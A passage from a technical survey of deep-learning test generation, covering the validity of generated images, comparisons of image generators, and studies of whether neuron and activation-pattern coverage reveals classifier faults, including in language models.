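DeepXplore's invalid images came from changing many pixels too strongly. The version in this study could brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a patch of random pixels, or alter random squares. The brightness changes turned some seeds almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella note that pixel-changing tools either set no limit or limit only each individual change, so small changes can add up. They suggest limiting the total distance from the seed. DLFuzz made smaller changes, and people recognised at least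 96 per cent of its images on every dataset.

Half of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images lost their class, which is surprising for such faint noise. SVHN's house-number photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the seeds too. To tell whether the noise or the original photographs caused the misreadings, people would need to judge the unmodified seeds in the same way.

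Sinvad had the opposite problem on SVHN, where its images looked like real house numbers but most showed a different digit from the seed. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad does badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the drawing network's internal values within the range observed during training. DeepJanus failed on SVHN because it turned coloured photographs into black-and-white outlines.

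These results probably understate how often a pure pattern search preserves the class. The study included only images that the classifier got wrong, and images that have changed class are overrepresented among those. A search that leaves the label out of its loss doesn't select for misclassified images, but the same bias returns once the tester picks out the misclassified ones as possible faults.

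### Automatic checks

Having people judge every image is expensive, so some testers use a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. A VAE compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from that code. It redraws images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a poor copy suggests an invalid image. Riccio and Tonella tried two VAE-based validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Together they accepted 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with people in 78 per cent of cases.

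The validators agreed with people far less on MNIST images from DeepXplore, the gradient-based tool. People accepted 75 of these images and rejected 18. DAIV accepted only 10 of the 75 but all 18 that people rejected, while SelfOracle accepted 15 of the 75 and all 18. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background, which is perfectly black in MNIST but not in these images. The wrong acceptances may come from nearly uniform images, which are easy for the validators to redraw. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

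Even a perfect validator of this kind would miss changes of class, because it only checks whether an image resembles the training data. For example, it would accept a 5 that has become a well-drawn 6.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced the validator DAIV and used it to check images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four MNIST and four SVHN networks. DAIV rejected 42 per cent of the images on average, including every image from DeepConcolic. A second validator, built on a different kind of model, rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. But people accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz images on which Riccio and Tonella's judges agreed, so the 42 per cent measures how unfamiliar the images are rather than how illegible they are.

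Images that a validator rejects still count towards neuron coverage. In one example from Dola and colleagues, the DeepXplore images that the validator accepted activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small MNIST network. Adding the rejected images raised the total to 42.

### Adding realism to the loss

Dola and colleagues also built the check into the search. Their program maximises

(DeepXplore's objective) + λ · p(x),

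where p(x) is the probability that the VAE assigns to redrawing the image x, and λ sets its weight. The gradient still changes pixels, but it now also pulls the image towards the training data. The program keeps an image only if the network gets it wrong and p(x) is above a threshold. Like DeepXplore, this method aims at internal neurons, but only one at a time.

From 200 seeds per network, the program found 191 accepted images across the four MNIST networks, while plain DeepXplore found 36. On SVHN, it found 141 and DeepXplore found 85. The average time per accepted image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. However, the same VAE was used to guide the search and to check the results, so these counts don't show that people would have recognised more of the images.

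To search for a target pattern, one would replace DeepXplore's objective with the negative of the margin loss. Too large a weight λ can stop the search early, as it can with a penalty on the distance from the seed.

### Searching for a code instead of pixels

Another remedy is to let an image generator, such as those in Song and colleagues' experiments, draw the picture. The search leaves both the image generator and the classifier unchanged and looks for a suitable list of input numbers, called a latent code. If y is the code, G(y) the picture and L the margin loss, the gradient with respect to the code is

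J(y)ᵀ · ∇L(G(y)),

where J(y) records how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. Software obtains this in one backward pass, from the chosen neurons through the classifier to the pixels and on through the image generator to the code.

For example, suppose the small network's inputs come from an image generator whose code is a single number, y, and which can produce only inputs of the form (y, 1 − 2y). At y = 0 it produces the earlier seed (0, 1), where the margin loss for the first-layer target plus, plus, minus has the gradient (−1, 3). The two input values change with y at rates of 1 and −2, so the gradient with respect to the code is (−1)(1) + (3)(−2) = −7. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the code to 0.7 and the input to (0.7, −0.4), which has the target pattern.

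Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used this kind of search to find out what single neurons in the output and hidden layers respond to. Their image generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in a late layer of a classifier. The search maximised the chosen neuron's value minus a small penalty on the length of the generator's input vector. It also clipped each number in that vector to a range based on real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

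Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that the images looked much more natural than earlier ones. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so a tester can't use a low margin loss as a sign that an image is recognisable.

They also tried to activate two neurons at once by adding their values. Often one neuron dominated, so a search for a bell pepper and a candle might produce only a bell pepper. They added a penalty on the difference between the two values to balance them. A margin loss should reduce this problem, because a neuron stops contributing to the loss once it reaches its margin.

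Another experiment tested whether the images reflected the neurons or only the image generator's tendencies. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colours, and for a third they blurred them. The same image generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurs for the neurons of the altered classes, so it could produce images unlike its training photographs. This helps it reach unusual activation patterns, but it also means that an image generator can produce invalid images.

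### Patterns that the image generator can't draw

Restricting the search to images the generator can produce can rule out a feasible pattern. In the example with the code y, neuron 1 is off only if y is below −0.5, and neuron 2 is on only if y is above 0.5. So no code gives the first-layer signs minus, plus, minus, although the input (0, −1) does. The generator's images can give four of the six first-layer patterns that fill a region.

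The loss can be much greater with more neurons. A linear image generator whose code has ten numbers can reach at most about 184 billion of the 2^64 sign patterns of a 64-neuron layer, or one in 100 million. Real image generators are not linear and can reach more, and many of the patterns they miss may belong only to meaningless images. But they may also miss some of the rare patterns a tester is looking for. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' image generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so it may be poor at reaching patterns that depend on faces.

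The search can also get stuck even when the image generator could draw an image that produces the chosen pattern, because the gradient has to pass through more layers. Many of Song and colleagues' searches for a code failed although a solution existed.

### Three kinds of image generator compared

More recent studies of image generators measure validity with human judges, but their searches use only the classifier's output. The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which covers VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model. The diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps, was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on each dataset.

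The search is a genetic algorithm and uses no gradient. It keeps a population of 25 codes, combines and randomly changes the best ones, and runs for up to 250 rounds. It minimises the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, and stops when the classifier's label changes. For each task and model, Maryam and colleagues drew 100 starting pictures and used those that the classifier labelled correctly. Two people from a pool of 364 human judges looked at each resulting image.

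The table gives results for the larger of two step sizes. Each entry shows how many of the misclassified images were valid and kept their class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

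The diffusion model produced the most usable tests for complex photographs, but the simpler models did better on digits. (The text says the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but 32 is the difference between 37 and 5, not the ratio.) On SVHN, no model produced more than 15 usable tests from 100 starting pictures at either step size. Counting only misclassified images would hide this, because nearly every search at the larger step size changed the predicted label.

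Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduced validity or label preservation. They credit this partly to the class label or text prompt that the GANs and the diffusion model receive, and partly to a rule that keeps the numbers in the code within the range observed beforehand. In preliminary experiments, this rule seemed essential.

The diffusion model takes about 1.9 seconds to draw an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN. A search that uses all 250 rounds draws 6,250 pictures. Drawing them one at a time takes about 3.4 hours with the diffusion model and two minutes with the GAN. A gradient search would need far fewer pictures, but it would have to pass the gradient back through all the denoising steps.

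### Staying closer to typical images

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple way to make a GAN's pictures more realistic. Truncation moves a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and a smaller ψ makes the image more typical. The main search blends the code of one class with that of another until the classifier's label changes, so it is also based only on the output. Two annotators then judged 25 of the resulting images for each setting.

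On MNIST, they accepted 44 per cent of images without truncation, 80 per cent at ψ = 0.6 and 68 per cent at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52, 68 and 64 per cent, in the same order. On Fashion-MNIST, they accepted at least 92 per cent at every fixed setting. The best value of ψ is uncertain because each setting had only 25 images, so one image changes the result by four percentage points. The accepted MNIST images were less varied at ψ = 0.6 than without truncation.

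The annotators saw the expected class and judged whether the image was a valid example of it. A "no" could therefore mean that the image was invalid or that it no longer belonged to that class. Knowing the expected class may also have made the annotators more lenient with ambiguous images.

Truncation makes it harder to reach unusual patterns. Suppose the codes in the one-number example range from −0.8 to 0.8 with an average of 0. At ψ = 0.6 they range only from −0.48 to 0.48, so the search can no longer reach the target plus, plus, minus, which needs a code above 0.5 and was easy to find before. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that lowers ψ separately for each starting code until it gets a usable picture. On MNIST, it needed 161 starting codes for 15 accepted images, compared with 455 for 20 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. A pattern search could likewise truncate only as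 much as each picture requires.

### Changing one feature at a time

The tools described so far change many things in an image at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the class should have changed. DETECT, the tool presented in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), changes one feature at a time. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN in which separate numbers, called style channels, control features such as pose, lighting or texture.

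1. Draw a picture from a random code and run the classifier on it.
2. Compute the gradient of the expected class's output value with respect to every style channel.
3. Keep the channels with the largest gradients and change each one separately, in the direction that lowers the output value.
4. If the output value changes a lot, ask a vision-language model (which can describe images in words) whether the changed feature matters for the task.
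5. If it doesn't matter, report that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. If it does, adjust the change until the label flips, and have the vision-language model label the new picture.

DETECT assigns a new expected label when a relevant feature changes instead of assuming that the seed's label still applies. For a classifier that detects glasses, for example, removing the glasses should change the label. Changing the person's eyebrows should have no effect, so a large effect points to a fault.

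The method depends on how well the channels separate the features. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for the style channels, compared with 0.54 for StyleGAN's intermediate code. They concede that the separation is imperfect, so changing the glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows. The vision-language model can also make mistakes, and then the new expected label is wrong.

DETECT targets only the classifier's output, but it already backpropagates from the classifier through the image generator to the latent code, as a pattern search would need to. A tester could replace the output value with the margin loss and rank the style channels by their effect on the chosen neurons. But changing a single channel would rarely give dozens of neurons their chosen signs, and each additional channel makes it harder to say which class the image should have.

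### Using an image generator for a target pattern

Riccio and Tonella suggest creating new images with a generator and then slightly changing their pixels. For a target pattern, the tester could search for a generator code until the loss stops falling, then make small, limited changes to the pixels of the best image. These changes may fix the last few signs even if no code gives the exact pattern, and DLFuzz's results suggest that slight changes usually leave an image recognisable.

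People should then say which class they see without being told the expected one, and they should be able to reject the image. Including some unmodified seed images also helps, because it shows how often people misread ordinary images from the same dataset.

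## Does reaching more patterns reveal more faults?

Reaching more patterns probably doesn't reveal more faults by itself. Test sets that activate more neurons don't reliably find more errors, and most of the coverage that erroneous inputs add seems to come from their being new rather than erroneous. But the main studies measure single neurons or the spread of their values, so they are weak evidence about joint patterns. Patterns typical of a class are more useful because they can help prove what a network does or detect an unfamiliar image.

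### The case for covering more patterns

In ordinary software, a fault in one branch of a program stays hidden until a test runs that branch. Suppose a postage program handles parcels over 30 kg in a separate branch, and that branch contains a mistake. A thousand tests with lighter parcels won't reveal it. Similarly, a ReLU network computes a separate affine function in each activation region, so a region's function goes unchecked if no test falls in that region.

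Activation patterns are less like program branches than they seem, because the affine functions a network applies under different patterns all come from the same weights. A programmer writes each branch separately, so one can be wrong while the next is right. Neighbouring affine functions also agree on their shared boundary, since the neuron that switches outputs zero there under either pattern. The network's output therefore can't jump at a boundary, and a new region often adds little new behaviour.

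Each test also checks only one point in its region. Suppose the small network labels an input A if neuron 4 has a larger output than neuron 5, and B if it has a smaller one. At (0.3, 1), neurons 4 and 5 output 5.1 and 3.1, so the label is A. At (0.6, 1), they output 7.2 and 8.2, so the label is B. Both inputs have the same full pattern, with every neuron on except neuron 2. If the correct label for both is A, the network gets the second wrong. A tester who found the first input and then kept only inputs with new patterns would discard the second, which shows the fault.

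Another problem with neuron coverage is that a single input can switch on almost every neuron. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, point out that maximising neuron coverage can mean searching for just one of the many conceivable patterns, the one with every neuron on. They imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. One picture containing both gives full coverage, although the tester hasn't tried a stop sign alone or an empty road. They add that even for ordinary programs, earlier research found no strong correlation between how much code tests run and how many faults they find.

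### An experiment with 2,095 test sets

Harel-Canada and colleagues then measured whether raising neuron coverage makes a test set better. They took 100 images at a time, with the classes equally represented, and altered them with one adversarial attack, either projected gradient descent or Carlini–Wagner. They did this for four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two networks that steer a car. Varying the settings gave 2,095 altered test sets, with over 200,000 images in total.

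To raise coverage, they added a regulariser, which is an extra term in the attack's loss. The extended Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

(loss that favours a wrong label) + (size of the change) + λ · (unevenness of the activations).

The unevenness of a layer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between its activations and a uniform distribution. For example, if four neurons output 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first accounts for the entire total and the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. If each outputs 1, the divergence is zero. Minimising this term raises the outputs of inactive neurons and lowers those of the strongest ones. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

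The regulariser raised coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled the outputs of each layer to between 0 and 1 and counted a neuron as on if its scaled output exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.75. At a threshold of 0, coverage had little room to rise because the unaltered images already covered 68 to 96 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network. At 0.2, they covered only 23 per cent on average, and the regulariser increased this coverage by an average of 17 per cent relative to its original value.

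The attacks also caused fewer errors as λ increased. On average, they succeeded on 65 per cent of images with λ at 0, 53 per cent at 1 and 35 per cent at 100,000. Any extra term with a large weight would make the search less effective at causing errors, so this drop alone doesn't show that coverage does harm. The main analysis therefore correlates the coverage of the test sets with three desirable qualities. Each row of the table is based on 64 correlations for different networks, attacks, thresholds and, for naturalness, two scores. A correlation of 0.7 or higher counts as strong.

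| Quality of the test set | Strong correlations in favour of coverage | Correlations against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with errors come from one MNIST network under one attack. Most of the other correlations are weak, and their averages are close to zero at every threshold above zero. So the results show that coverage is an unreliable guide to errors, but they are weaker evidence that raising coverage makes a test set worse.

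The evidence on naturalness is more consistent. One of the two scores, the Fréchet inception distance, uses the internal values of another network to compare the altered images with the originals. A lower distance means they are more alike. On average, the distance rose with coverage for both attacks at every threshold. For example, one test set had coverage of 0.29 and a distance of 0.10, while another had coverage of 0.33 and a distance of 2.96. Harel-Canada and colleagues left MNIST out of this comparison because the scores suit natural photographs.

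They measured the balance of predicted classes with an evenness score, the entropy of the predictions divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 if the network predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. They conclude that raising coverage skews the predictions, but their correlations don't support this well. The average correlations are slightly positive, so higher coverage went with slightly more balanced predictions.

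A separate MNIST experiment supports the conclusion better. Images of the digit 8 tend to switch on the most neurons and images of 6 the fewest. The experiment took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and used the regulariser to raise their coverage by about 40 per cent, after which the network classified 45 per cent of all the images as 8. A search can therefore raise coverage by pushing many images towards the class whose images switch on the most neurons. The reported evenness of 0.26 can't be right, though, because the score is at least 0.30 when one of ten classes has 45 per cent of the predictions.

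Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test sets from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, which distorts driving scenes, and found only one strong correlation in favour of coverage. They stress that they found a lack of correlation and did not establish a cause. They don't call neuron coverage useless, but advise combining it with other aims, such as naturalness and balance.

The experiment's regulariser pushes every image towards evenly spread activity, whereas target patterns require some neurons to be off and differ from one search to the next. The 2,095 test sets are therefore good evidence about neuron coverage, but not about the joint patterns a tester would target.

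### Faults that adversarial attacks miss

Yan and colleagues also criticised coverage in 2020, after comparing a coverage-driven tool with an adversarial attack. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated that comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, with more networks, more attacks and an additional dataset of satellite images.

The coverage-driven tool, DeepHunter, makes random changes to images, such as brightening, blurring or rotating them, and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. It doesn't use gradients to target chosen neurons. The comparison was between DeepHunter and two adversarial attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

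Most of the results are evidence against the usefulness of coverage. The attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large). Adding more coverage-raising images to the training data didn't steadily improve the networks either.

Yang and colleagues also separated misclassified images that raised coverage from those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. If coverage identified the more valuable tests, the images that raised it should have produced better networks. None of the differences on eleven measures of quality was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487), though a larger experiment might still find a small difference.

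More favourably, DeepHunter and the two attacks seem to expose different faults. Retraining on adversarial images is a common way to repair a network, but after retraining with the two attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's tests was significantly lower than before (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images likewise failed to repair the errors the attacks had found.

DeepHunter and the attacks found different faults even when they could make similar changes to an image. DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which the attacks can't do, so Yang and colleagues checked whether this explained the difference by building two restricted versions of the tool. One could change only contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, while the other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. Retraining with the attacks gave no more protection against the first version, whose changes were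 similar to the attacks', than against the second.

This qualifies the criticism of coverage, because the kind of errors a method finds matters as well as the number. A method that finds ten errors that remain after retraining is still worth running, even if another finds 100 that retraining can repair. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured defect detection by the share of images misclassified, so they couldn't have seen such a difference.

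It is less clear whether coverage guidance helped find these faults. Yang and colleagues didn't run DeepHunter without it, and random changes alone might have exposed the same faults. The retraining comparison supports this possibility, since images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than images that didn't. Retraining also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), which may explain part of the drop on DeepHunter's tests.

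### Coverage that includes relations between neurons

Newer criteria try to avoid the weaknesses of counting neurons one by one. Yuan and colleagues introduced one called neural coverage, or NLC, in 2023. It uses the exact outputs of neurons instead of thresholds and measures how much the outputs vary across a test set and how they vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

(1/m²) · Σ |covariance of neuron i and neuron j|,

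where the sum runs over all pairs i and j and includes each neuron paired with itself. The total for a network is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a proper coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite.

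Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with 10 and −10 gives 100, and starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest value was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total. Since NLC has no maximum, a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

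These objections don't apply to a count of activation patterns. Adding a test can't lower the count, the order of the tests doesn't change it, and it has a maximum, though one far too large to reach in practice.

Yuan and colleagues assumed that any good criterion must give a higher score to a test set that reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues object that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults but cover little of the network's normal behavior.

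Yuan and colleagues treated test images with slight adversarial changes that didn't alter their predicted labels as a weak test set. Kim and colleagues compared such images with the originals using 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The original CIFAR-10 test images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. A difference of two doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it contradicts the assumption that they must be worse.

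Kim and colleagues still see some value in coverage testing. They recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately and judging coverage criteria by how they respond to many kinds of fault, including mistakes developers really make. Nearly all studies so far have used adversarial examples, and no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

### The same question for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute from images to text by measuring seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Their models ranged from BERT, which has 110 million parameters (fewer in its lighter variant), to a version of LLaMA with 7 billion, which is small by current standards. They averaged each neuron's values over all the words or parts of words in a text.

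An erroneous input might raise coverage because the model misclassifies it or merely because it is new, and their experiment separates these two reasons. They started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that kept the model's label the same, such as "How" misspelt as "Htow". The other had a similar change that altered the label, such as "medicine" misspelt as "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, the second set of copies should raise it much more than the first.

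The harmless and harmful changes raised coverage by almost the same amount. One criterion counts neurons whose values fall outside the range seen in training. For models such as LLaMA that generate text word by word, the harmless changes raised coverage on this criterion by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. The gap was larger for neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 1.9 points with the harmless changes and 4.1 with the harmful ones.

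Across all 33 combinations of model type and criterion setting, harmful changes raised coverage by an average of about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless ones. The paper gives this difference as both 0.28 and 0.32, but the values in its table average 0.23. By the table's values, harmless changes raised coverage about 95 per cent as much as harmful ones. Some of the differences are statistically significant, so coverage responds slightly to errors, but the effect is far too small to identify them.

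Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It was higher for test sets with more widely spread texts in 26 of the 33 combinations, and for test sets with better-balanced classes in 30. Using single-neuron coverage to guide how new texts were created increased the number of adversarial examples by either 3.35 or 4.56 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria help to assess simple kinds of diversity but do little to reveal adversarial errors. They advise testers to combine several criteria and to weigh the small benefit against the computation they require for large models.

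They left out t-way combinations and sign-sign coverage because both take too much computation on large models. The other three studies didn't measure these criteria either, so it is still unknown whether reaching more patterns reveals more faults when the targets fix several signs at once. The little evidence available gives no strong reason for optimism, since Sun and colleagues' tests for two MNIST networks covered nearly all of a set of neuron pairs but included few adversarial examples.

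### Patterns that are typical of a class

A pattern can reveal a lot about the predicted class even if collecting patterns is a poor way to find faults. Take the small network with classes A and B again. The difference that decides the label is

z5 − z4 = a1 + 13·a2 − 6·a3,

where a1, a2 and a3 are the outputs of the first layer. If neuron 3 is off, a3 is zero and the difference can't be negative. It is zero only if neurons 1 and 2 output zero as well, which happens only at the origin. Every other input that leaves neuron 3 off therefore gets the label B. These inputs fill five of the network's twelve regions, so full pattern coverage would require five tests there. The proof needs none and holds for every point in all five.

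*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) looks for such patterns in real data. For each class, it marks a neuron as on (a plus) if nearly all images of the class switch it on, and as off if hardly any do. All other neurons get a star. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a neuron that is on for 995 of 1,000 images gets a plus, and one that is on for 600 gets a star. A verification program then tries to prove that no input with this partial pattern receives a different label.

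Earlier specifications covered only inputs close to a reference image, which seldom include any other real image. Activation patterns also cover inputs further away. On MNIST, the paper verified a large part of the input space using patterns that 84 per cent of the data follow. On CIFAR-10, adding a pattern to the specification made the proof hold ten times as far from the reference image.

Fixing more signs makes a proof easier but excludes more images. If 100 neurons each independently have the typical sign for 99 per cent of a class's images, only 37 per cent of those images have all 100 typical signs. Geng and colleagues therefore look for minimal patterns, which fix only the signs needed for the proof. In the small network, one sign out of six is enough for class B. On real classifiers, they found that minimal patterns use a much smaller share of the neurons and can extend the verified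 region by several orders of magnitude.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that uses class patterns while a classifier is running. The monitor warns the user if the Hamming distance between an image's pattern and every pattern stored for the predicted class is greater than a chosen limit. Suppose it has stored the first-layer patterns (+, −, −) and (+, +, −) for class B. The input (0, −1) gets the label B with the pattern (−, +, −), which differs from the second stored pattern in one sign. The monitor warns if the limit is zero but not if it is one. In the paper's experiments, with a suitable limit, the monitor flagged a considerable share of the misclassified test images with few false alarms.

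Such a warning can be useful even if most flagged images are correctly classified. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 images, and the classifier misclassifies 100 of those 500 but only 95 of the other 9,500. A person who checks the flagged images looks at 5 per cent of the total and finds just over half the errors.

This fits with the poor results for coverage, because the monitor compares the pattern with the label, while coverage doesn't depend on the label. Suppose a classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8, and the image produces a pattern common among 3s but unknown among 8s. The monitor raises an alarm, but coverage doesn't increase because ordinary 3s have already produced the pattern. Harmless noise can also produce a new pattern and raise coverage even though the classifier makes no error.

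Class patterns also have limits. A proof shows which label the network gives, not what a person would see, and images full of noise can have the same pattern as a clear digit. An attacker can alter an image so that its internal values closely match those of another class, as Sabour and colleagues did with photographs. A monitor might well accept such an image, because its pattern would probably be typical of the wrong label.

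Gradient search can test a class pattern before anyone relies on it. The tester uses the pattern as the target and adds a term to the loss that favours a different label. Finding an input with the pattern and a different label refutes the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove the specification true.
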